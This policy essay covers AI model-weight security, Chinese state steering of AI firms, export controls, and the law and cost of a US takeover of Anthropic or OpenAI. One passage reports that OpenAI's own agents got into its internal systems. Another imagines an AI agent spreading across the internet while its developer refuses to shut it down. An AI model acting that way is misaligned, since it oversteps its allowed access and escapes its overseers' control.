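The most widely used standard for measuring AI companies' security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organization RAND. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and sending in soldiers. They estimated who could carry out each one against a technology company with ordinary defenses. For example, they estimated that an amateur would have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and using a flaw in the company's machine-learning software, and that one of the most capable states would have a more than 80 percent chance (RAND 2024, summary).

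The study groups attackers by ability and sets a security level (SL) against each group:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defense |
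| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks except to serve users, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes. A thief who can send out 100 megabits per second will copy it in about two days. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, the theft takes about six months, and the guards have a much better chance of noticing. A model's answers are mostly text and need little capacity. Some of RAND's experts still thought that such limits would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

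An exploit like EternalBlue is tiny compared with a model's weights, and someone could carry it out of a building on almost any storage device. In this respect, weights are easier to guard than the NSA's tools were. But Microsoft could make EternalBlue much less useful by issuing a patch, whereas no patch can disable a stolen copy of a model.

RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Only a government can grant clearances, and it usually knows more than a company about what foreign spies are planning. Defenders at this level also have to expect attacks that exploit flaws unknown to the public, and intelligence agencies have much of the experience with such attacks. But RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker,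 while others believed that no defense would seriously hinder the most capable states.

A change of ownership would not bring a laboratory to SL5 quickly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 requirements for facilities, hardware and staff that developers need to start planning now, and its target date for protection against top states is 2028 or 2029. A government that took over OpenAI tomorrow would have to use the company's existing buildings and computers in the meantime.

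### How well the companies protect their models

Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* summarizes a Financial Times report that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, the middle of the scale. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, said that neither was fully at SL3. The newspaper got the ratings from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the ratings, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

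Anthropic's own account is consistent with the ratings. In its August 2026 risk report, analyzed in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company claims to be protected against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It doesn't claim protection against sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of software flaws, and says no frontier AI developer can yet stop them. Anthropic lists ten defenses, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It withholds its caveats about six of them and doesn't say which six, so outsiders can't easily judge how strong the defenses are. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it uses several layers of defense, according to Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*.

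The companies have less excuse for missing SL3 than for missing SL5. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) divides the level into 262 controls and estimates that a company could introduce them within six to 12 months. Anthropic and OpenAI have the money to introduce them. They also had a warning in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's own agents got into its internal systems.

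There is no public evidence that hackers have taken a frontier model's weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Weights have leaked from other companies: a Meta model spread online in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral escaped through a customer in early 2024. The other known incidents involve different losses:

- In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with companies in China.
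- In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at its data-labeling suppliers had obtained an access key they should not have had. For about two weeks, the key gave them use of Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Nobody took the weights.
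- American companies accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the accused. China rejects such claims, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports.

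Better security for a model's weights does nothing to stop distillation, because the copier only needs the answers that customers receive. Some copiers buy records of other people's conversations. A nationalized company would have the same problem as long as it had customers. Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive if companies find a way to stop distillation.

### One guarded site or several company sites

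Supporters of a state-led project sometimes argue that one well-defended site is safer than several poorly defended ones. To see what this would gain and lose, suppose five companies each keep one model, and thieves have a 5 percent chance of robbing each company in a given year. Now suppose the state moves all five models to a single site, where thieves also have a 5 percent chance of getting in each year but take everything if they do.

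| In one year | Five separate sites | One shared site |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one model | 23% | 5% |
| Chance of losing all five | About 1 in 3 million | 5% |
| Average number of models lost | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The shared site is much better if a rival power needs only one good model to catch up, though that advantage disappears once the chance of a theft there passes 23 percent. Separate sites look better if the models have different strengths, or if losing all of them would be far worse than losing one. A shared site would have fewer entrances to watch, and the state could pay for better guards, but it would also attract every rival's best spies.

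The figure for losing all five is too optimistic because it assumes that thefts are independent. Companies use much of the same software and hire one another's staff, so one software flaw or one group of spies could compromise several of them. The calculation also leaves out other weaknesses of a shared site, where a fire, sabotage or one bad security rule could stop all of the country's frontier research at once.

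To get the full benefit, the site would also have to stop serving the public directly. Companies run copies of their models in many data centers so that customers get quick answers, and RAND found that nobody yet knew how to offer such a service at SL5. A state that wanted both secrecy and customers would have to spread copies the same way. A military model with a few hundred users would be much easier to secure.

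Researchers' knowledge is harder to secure than the weights. According to a later RAND report, the techniques behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Gathering the best researchers in one place would help them learn more from each other, but it would also help a spy among them learn more. At Los Alamos, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on regular talks where scientists from different groups discussed the whole project, even though the general in charge objected. The talks probably helped the scientists finish the bomb sooner, but Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, could attend them too.

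### State help without state ownership

The US government already gives companies it does not own many of the things SL5 would require, including clearances, secret intelligence and approved buildings. Roughly 10,000 companies hold clearances for classified work, and their employees build fighter aircraft and spy satellites under government security rules. The arrangement is imperfect, though. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal data about American military aircraft from Boeing and other contractors.

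Several proposals would extend this to AI. Rosen wants the companies to receive classified threat assessments and specialized security expertise. The think tank IFP has proposed a national effort to reach SL5. These proposals could build on some existing cooperation, since Trump's June 2026 order uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the voluntary 30-day review should cover.

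Help alone may not be enough, because isolating computers and limiting employees' access make research harder, and a company could fall behind if its competitors didn't do the same. This is the best security argument for public ownership, since the state could accept the delay. But Congress could instead require every frontier company to reach SL3 within a year and SL4 by a later date, and let NSA specialists test the defenses by trying to steal the weights. Anne Neuberger, a former senior NSA official, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" to protect themselves. A common rule would remove the disadvantage against American competitors, but neither it nor public ownership would remove the disadvantage against Chinese ones.

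Clearances would be the hardest part under either arrangement. Many researchers at the leading companies are foreign citizens, who can rarely get full American clearances, and some of the others would not want a job that restricted their travel and publications. A company could reduce this problem by requiring clearances only for the few people who handle the weights directly. But the government can withdraw clearances, so a company that could not operate without them would find it harder to refuse the government's other demands.

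## China's control over its AI companies

Both sides of the American debate cite China. Supporters of government control say that private companies with weak security and no common plan can't hold off a rival that directs its whole industry, so Washington must take charge to win the race. Opponents say that government control would slow American companies down and let China overtake them. Private shareholders own most of Alibaba, and a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for DeepSeek's early work, but both sides tend to picture Chinese AI companies as arms of the state.

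### How Beijing directs companies it doesn't own

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, decides which chatbots the Chinese public can use. Since August 2023, companies have had to register a public chatbot and assess its security before launch. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions on risks such as subversion and discrimination, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a separate list. Registration therefore works like a license for release, but it mostly concerns content and doesn't apply to models that companies use only internally.

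The state also holds small special shares, similar to golden shares, in some technology companies. In 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A fund linked to the internet regulator later took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. These shares gave officials a say over news and video. There is little public evidence that officials have used them to decide how a company trains its models.

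Money and computing power have more influence on what companies build. Government agencies and state-owned companies are large customers. The Cairo Review describes plans for the biggest state-owned companies to invest more in computing and work with private firms on shared projects. In late 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. The Financial Times reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used these chips. A private company can turn down these incentives, but it then pays more for computing than competitors that accept them.

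Officials can also tell a company privately what they want. Companies with at least three Communist Party members are supposed to have a party branch, and regulators often give instructions in meetings without publishing an order. Outsiders usually learn about these instructions from unnamed sources, so the evidence for them is weaker than for a published rule.

The Cairo Review calls this system "state steering". It predicts that Beijing would consider tougher measures if, for example, a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if a war over Taiwan threatened the chip supply. Even then, it says, officials would probably start with tighter licensing, control over computing power and direct instructions before seizing anything.

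### DeepSeek and the Huawei chips

DeepSeek trained R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, on chips from the American company Nvidia. Regulators then encouraged it to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. The next model, R2, ran into persistent technical problems, and the team couldn't complete a successful training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Huawei chips for inference, which means running a finished model. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) reports that the chip problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch.

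Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and one fault can interrupt all of them. Developers also have years of experience with Nvidia's software but much less with Huawei's.

The account comes from three unnamed people, and "encouraged" could mean anything from a suggestion to an order. If it is accurate, state direction set one of China's best AI companies back several months. DeepSeek still improved. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, DeepSeek's R1 scored about 139 in January 2025 and its V3.2 about 145 in December. But Alibaba's Qwen3 had already reached 145 in July. DeepSeek may have lost its lead among Chinese developers because of the failed switch, though the margins of error overlap and Beijing had encouraged its competitors to use Huawei chips too.

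In April 2026 DeepSeek released a new model adapted to run on Huawei chips, but two people in the chip industry said that DeepSeek had still used Nvidia chips to train it (The Business Times, *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*). In June the government of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, announced that a cluster of 1,000 Huawei Ascend chips had post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts a model that already works and usually takes much less computing than the original training. Chinese chips were still struggling with full training (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

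Beijing's pressure may still succeed. Chipmakers learn what to fix from demanding customers, and Huawei now has one in DeepSeek. In September the two companies announced shared software for programming Ascend chips, tested on a system of 128 chips. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that the chips had not caught up with Nvidia's. By October DeepSeek was helping to shape the design of future Huawei chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. If DeepSeek eventually trains a leading model on Huawei's chips, Beijing will have given up a few months in 2025 for some independence from American suppliers. A private company would have had little reason to do that unless it expected to lose access to Nvidia's chips.

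### The effect of American export controls

DeepSeek did have reason to expect that. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which is largely why Beijing promotes Chinese chips. This makes it hard to say which government is responsible for a Chinese company's problems, though some cases are clearer than others.

Beijing was mostly responsible for the R2 delay. DeepSeek evidently had access to enough Nvidia chips for training, since it went back to them after its attempt to use Huawei chips failed. American export controls do much more to explain why Chinese training runs are smaller. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, is 25 times higher.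 Chinese companies also have less money to spend, so export controls can't account for the whole difference.

Beijing has made the shortage worse. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China. He later said Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy it because "they want to develop their own", according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Trump had an interest in blaming Beijing, and members of Congress were pressing for closer oversight of how Chinese buyers used the chips. Still, his account fits Beijing's treatment of DeepSeek and state-funded data centers.

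Chinese companies had also been renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which a new American rule restricted in November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of their top speed, those chips would take about two years to train a model as large as China's largest.

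Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors* reports that Alibaba is already training its next models on its own chips and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips for its next flagship model. If Chinese AI progress slows in 2027, the new US chip rule will be a more likely cause than anything Beijing has done.

### Travel permits and the sale of Manus

Beijing has also restricted travel by the people who build the models. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and managers of state-owned companies, but extending them to private firms was unusual. Officials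 chose people by their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. By late September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

The restrictions keep researchers in China from taking their knowledge to an American company. They also give young engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough to be put on the list, and Chinese researchers in California a reason not to return. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ACS that China had done well at bringing talent home but that these "might be one way journeys". It is too early to know whether the policy has kept more people in China than it has driven away.

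Founders have also lost some of their freedom to sell their companies. Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion in December 2025. The Chinese government reviewed the sale on security grounds, reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China during the review, and made Meta undo the purchase. Anyone starting a Chinese AI company now has to consider that the state might block its most profitable sale, even if the company moves abroad. That risk reduces the reward for success, much as a civil-service pay limit would at a nationalized American laboratory.

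China may restrict exports of the models next. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a license to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters and none above the computing threshold. Companies had to start registering exports immediately, although the scope of the rules was still unsettled in late November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

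The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control. But the rules could hold back Chinese companies that want foreign customers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, far above the limit.

### How far behind Chinese models are

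If all this government direction were crippling, Chinese models should be falling further behind. Researchers usually measure the gap as the number of months between the release of a leading model and the release of a Chinese or open model that matches it. Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have both published comparisons, AISI's in July 2026 under the title *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* is more favorable to China and finds that the gap has closed almost completely.

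| Source | What it compares | Gap | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | The best Chinese and American models on many tests | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Mostly describes 2023 to 2025 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | The best open and closed models on many tests | 4 months on average | Open models aren't all Chinese |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and leading closed models on hacking | 4 to 7 months | Covers only hacking |
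| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | The top model from each country | American lead of 2.7 percent | Doesn't show how long catching up would take |

AISI's test is the most detailed. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as American models from February. In a longer simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so by this measure Chinese companies were catching up. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

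These figures could still make Chinese companies look closer to the lead than they are. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and neither Chinese model in AISI's test had matched them. American companies also have unreleased models. And if Chinese companies have copied American models through distillation, as American companies allege, part of the gap measures how quickly they can copy. A company that relies on copying could stay four months behind for years without being able to take the lead.

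Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford as saying that American and Chinese models have "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. Their different tests may explain the disagreement, but Epoch AI's result fits better with AISI's. The most reasonable estimate is that Chinese models were several months behind in mid-2026 and had gained some ground despite tighter direction from Beijing.

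### Whether control would win or lose the race

This record gives little support to the claim that the US government must take control of AI companies to win the race with China. The United States has stayed ahead by relying on private companies, and China has come close mainly by doing the same. State-owned China Telecom announced in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips, but it has not become one of the country's leading developers. The US government's most powerful tool in the race has been its control of chip exports, which does not require it to own or direct an AI company.

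The opposite claim, that government control would make the United States lose the race, depends on how much control slows American progress. Suppose American models are six months ahead and Chinese companies keep up their pace. China would catch up in two years if control made American progress a quarter slower, and in five years if it made progress a tenth slower. A single mistake like the one with R2 could erase most of the lead at once.

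But Chinese companies may not be able to keep up their pace without American models to learn from. In that case, slowing the American industry would also slow Chinese progress, and the American lead would last longer than this calculation suggests. American chip controls would also help preserve that lead. A safety rule that delays American companies by a few weeks a year is therefore unlikely to end it, though a takeover might if it drives away researchers or forces a company to change its chips.

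Beijing has left its AI companies in private hands, which is some evidence that state ownership is harmful. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover could damage the incentives that China's AI industry depends on. A nationalized laboratory might lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Chinese policy documents strongly emphasize attracting talent and reforming pay, and a 2025 law promises support for private firms. Beijing has probably drawn the same conclusion, though it hasn't explained its reasons.

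Another, simpler explanation for China's restraint is that buying an AI company would give the government little extra control, because it can already refuse to register a chatbot, stop a founder from boarding a plane and undo a sale to Meta. Washington has far fewer of these powers, so ownership would add more to its control than to Beijing's. Americans can therefore learn something from China's restraint about the drawbacks of ownership, but not much about its benefits. The travel limits also show that a state can scare off talent without owning the companies.

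### Whether foreign users would switch to Chinese models

The Cairo Review makes a different argument about losing the race. It says American control over access would make Chinese open models more attractive abroad, because customers would worry that Washington might cut them off. Customers had good reason to worry in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the government partly lifted it after about two weeks, according to Nairametrics' *China moves to restrict global access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

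A business that has downloaded an open model doesn't face this risk, because it can run the model on its own computers, where neither the American nor the Chinese government can turn it off. It also doesn't have to send its data to the developer. These advantages matter a lot to a hospital or bank that builds its systems around a model, and it may not matter much to them that the model is four months behind the best American one.

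But many foreign users had already chosen Chinese models because they are cheap. AISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. A price difference that large would make it hard to tell how many customers left because of the June order, and nobody has yet shown that a significant number did.

Beijing has also made Chinese models less dependable. If it adopts the October proposal, a foreign company could keep any Chinese model it had already downloaded but might have to wait for an export license to get the next one. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty this creates for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Alibaba models. The proposal would not restrict ordinary online access, and the ministry has promised automatic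 licenses for some open-source exports. Even so, a customer who wants protection from both governments might do better with an open model from a French company such as Mistral, or with several suppliers.

The Cairo Review's warning is most convincing when applied to sudden restrictions on who may use a model. A safety test with published criteria, or US government ownership of nonvoting shares, gives foreign customers much less reason to leave. If a sudden restriction leads them to switch to open models, it may make the US government's own safety problem worse, since users can remove the safeguards from those models.

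## The steel seizure of 1952 and the price of a takeover

The Chinese government undid the sale of Manus without having to win a lawsuit. If an American president took over an AI company, its shareholders would probably sue within days. They would cite a 1952 case in which the Supreme Court made President Truman give back the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Even if the government won, it would have to pay for what it took, and in early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth about $2.9 trillion.

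### Truman and the steel mills

In the spring of 1952, American soldiers were fighting in Korea and the United Steelworkers were about to strike over pay. A federal board had recommended a raise, but the steel companies wanted a larger price increase than the government would allow. On April 8, hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's mills. Sawyer left the companies' presidents in charge and told them to run the mills for the government.

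Instead of seizing the mills, Truman could have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to keep the workers on the job for 80 days. But Teaching American History explains that Congress had passed the act over his veto and that many people considered it anti-labor. The union had also already postponed its strike for more than 80 days at his request.

The mill owners argued that Truman's order amounted to making law, which is the job of Congress. The government replied that he had acted to prevent a national catastrophe. Justice Hugo Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) sets out both arguments. The Court ruled 6–3 for the owners on June 2, holding that neither the Constitution nor any law had given Truman the power to seize the mills. The workers then struck for 53 days. The war effort survived, which makes the government's prediction of catastrophe look exaggerated.

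The courts moved quickly, but the government still held the mills for eight weeks. A district judge ruled against Sawyer in April, but an appeals court suspended the ruling, according to the case report on FindLaw. The delay mattered little for steel, because the owners got back the same mills. Officials who held an AI company for eight weeks could copy its model weights, and no court could be sure of recovering every copy. So a president who expected to lose in court might still think a seizure worthwhile. The company's best protection would be an emergency order from a judge in the first few hours.

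### Jackson's test for presidential power

Lawyers today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on Black's opinion. Jackson agreed with the result but thought a president's power depends on what Congress has said about the matter. He described three situations.

A president's legal authority is strongest when Congress has authorized the action. If Congress passed a law that allowed a takeover of an AI company under certain conditions, shareholders could dispute little except whether the conditions were met and how much the government owed them. No such law exists. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would only have officials study nationalization, so passing it would not help a president who wanted to take over a company.

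When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on how urgent the situation is. This is probably a president's best hope without a new law. A president might rely on it if an AI agent were spreading across the internet and its developer refused to shut it down. Louis Fisher's article *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* points out that only Black and one other justice insisted on specific authority from a law or the Constitution. The other seven left at least some room for action in an emergency, and three of them thought Truman's emergency was serious enough. But an emergency like the spreading agent would justify shutting down the agent much more easily than keeping the company.

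A president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, as Jackson thought Truman had. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants during labor disputes. It had also passed narrower seizure laws, but Truman had not met their conditions. One of them, from 1948, is still in force and lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces. Nobody knows whether a court would treat a data center as a plant and a model as something it produces. If it did not, a judge could conclude that Congress passes a law when it wants to allow a seizure and has not passed one that covers this case.

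Supporters of nationalization should therefore be careful about forcing a vote. If the new Congress passed a licensing law in 2027 and rejected an amendment on public ownership, a president who later seized a company would be in much the same position as Truman.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Officials would probably try the Defense Production Act of 1950 first. It originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The act now mostly lets the president require a company to accept an order for national defense and fill it before its other orders. The Pentagon uses this power for roughly 300,000 orders a year, most of them routine. President Trump used the act in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators, and President Biden used it in 2022 to speed up the supply of baby formula.

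Other parts of the act let the government pay companies to expand production or require them to provide information. Biden's 2023 reporting order on AI relied on the power to require information. Anyone who willfully refuses a priority order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. A company like Anthropic could easily afford the fine, but its executives would take the prison sentence seriously.

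Lawyers disagree about whether the government could use the act to make a company retrain a model with fewer safeguards. The government could argue that the act covers services and technical information as well as goods, and that AI companies already adapt their models for public agencies. On that argument, a model that refuses fewer military requests is a variation on an existing product, as an army truck is a variation on a civilian one.

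The companies have several replies. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier turn down an order for items or services it doesn't provide, although the department can direct otherwise. The act also excludes employment contracts, so the government could not use it to make a particular engineer do the retraining. And a company could claim that deciding what a model will say is speech protected by the First Amendment. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case before the courts settled the question.

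An order to hand over the weights would be even harder to defend. Anthropic sells the use of its models but keeps the weights as a trade secret, and the Supreme Court decided in 1984 that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. A government that took a permanent copy would probably owe compensation. The Court has also become more suspicious when officials use old laws in surprising new ways. When it ended a federal ban on evictions in 2021, it said that Congress must speak clearly to give an agency powers of such economic importance.

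The government would very likely win a case over using the Defense Production Act to get priority access to an ordinary AI service. It would have a weaker case for making a company retrain a model, and the weakest for taking the model's weights. The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 but never tested the theory in court.

### How a court would set the price

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts usually take this to mean fair market value, the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They base it on the owner's loss rather than the property's value to the government. So if a president took over Anthropic in the belief that its next model would decide a war, the government would not have to pay extra for that military value unless investors shared the belief and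 had already bid up the shares.

Anthropic became much easier to value when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. They closed at $126 on December 4, giving the company a market value of about $1.66 trillion, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), a German report for investors. Buying the whole company would probably cost more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* explains that the usual valuation of $1.5 trillion at the $83 offering price included employees' stock options and restricted shares. Counted that way, the company was worth nearly $2.3 trillion at $126 a share, though the government would owe less than the full share price for options that employees still had to pay to exercise.

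OpenAI has no public share price. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, reports that it raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives the same valuation but describes the fundraising as unfinished on December 1. In September, OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.

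The US government spends roughly $7 trillion a year on everything, including pensions, health care and the armed forces.

| What the government buys | Cost in early December 2026 | Share of a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, issued shares only | $1.66 trillion | 24% |
| Anthropic, with employee options and restricted shares | Up to $2.3 trillion | 33% |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 18% |
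| Both companies, using the lower figure for Anthropic | $2.91 trillion | 42% |
| Both companies, with a 30 percent premium | $3.78 trillion | 54% |

The last row is there because buyers of whole companies usually pay a premium over the market price, and shareholders would ask a court for that premium too.

Comparing the price with annual spending slightly overstates the burden, because the government would borrow the money and own something valuable afterward. At 4 percent interest, $2.91 trillion of new debt would cost about $116 billion a year. The companies could not currently cover that, since they had combined operating losses of about $14 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost all at OpenAI. The Treasury would have to pay the interest and the losses until the companies made profits, and slowing development for safety reasons would delay those profits.

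The government would also inherit Anthropic's contracts. finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026) puts the company's future spending commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. The total is well above the $518 billion Common Dreams reported in October. The government would not owe this money on the day of the purchase, but it would have to keep paying or negotiate its way out.

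### Why a threat of seizure invites lawsuits

The valuation date alone could change the price of a takeover by hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 on November 25, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. At that price the issued shares were worth about $970 billion. Nine days later they were worth about $690 billion more.

The government would also move the price by talking about a takeover. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.66 trillion if the government leaves it alone, and investors come to believe that there is a one-in-four chance of a seizure that pays them only $1 trillion. The company's value should then fall to about $1.5 trillion:

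*0.75 × 1.66 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.495*.

If the seizure followed, the government could cite the market price of $1.5 trillion. Shareholders would answer that the threat of seizure had lowered the price, and courts generally try to exclude changes in value caused by the taking itself. The two sides would be about $165 billion apart.

Regulating a company before buying it would make the dispute over price harder to settle. The government doesn't normally owe shareholders anything when a new safety rule reduces a company's value, unless the rule is so severe that it amounts to taking the property. If a strict license cut Anthropic's value by 30 percent and the government bought the company a year later, it would pay about $500 billion less. Shareholders would claim that the license was the first step of the takeover, and a judge would have to decide whether officials had wanted safer models or a lower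 price. Even if the regulator had acted honestly, its emails could be used as evidence for years, and public statements by officials in favor of nationalization would strengthen the shareholders' case.

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the worldwide export restrictions that forced it to turn off two models in June and warns investors that similar measures could follow, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. This warning may weaken later complaints from shareholders, who bought knowing the risk. It could also help them show that the government's actions had already made the share price too low.

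The takeover of the insurer AIG shows how long such disputes can last. A company led by AIG's former chief executive sued the government for $25 billion in 2011 and had raised its claim to about $40 billion by the trial in 2014. A judge decided in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers when it demanded nearly 80 percent of AIG's shares, but awarded nothing because the shares would have been worthless without the rescue. An appeals court threw out the claim in 2017, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year. Shareholders in a healthy AI company would have a far better claim to damages than those of AIG, which was close to bankruptcy.

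### Seizing two shares instead of the company

Porcaro (2026) suggests in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government might be able to pay far less than the full price. With an ordinary company, it could seize 51 percent of the shares and replace the board. For Anthropic and OpenAI together, that would cost about $1.5 trillion. But Anthropic separates control from wealth much more sharply than an ordinary company. A trust holds a single "Class T" share that lets it appoint most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders holds a "Class F" share with 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither share has any claim on the company's economic value.

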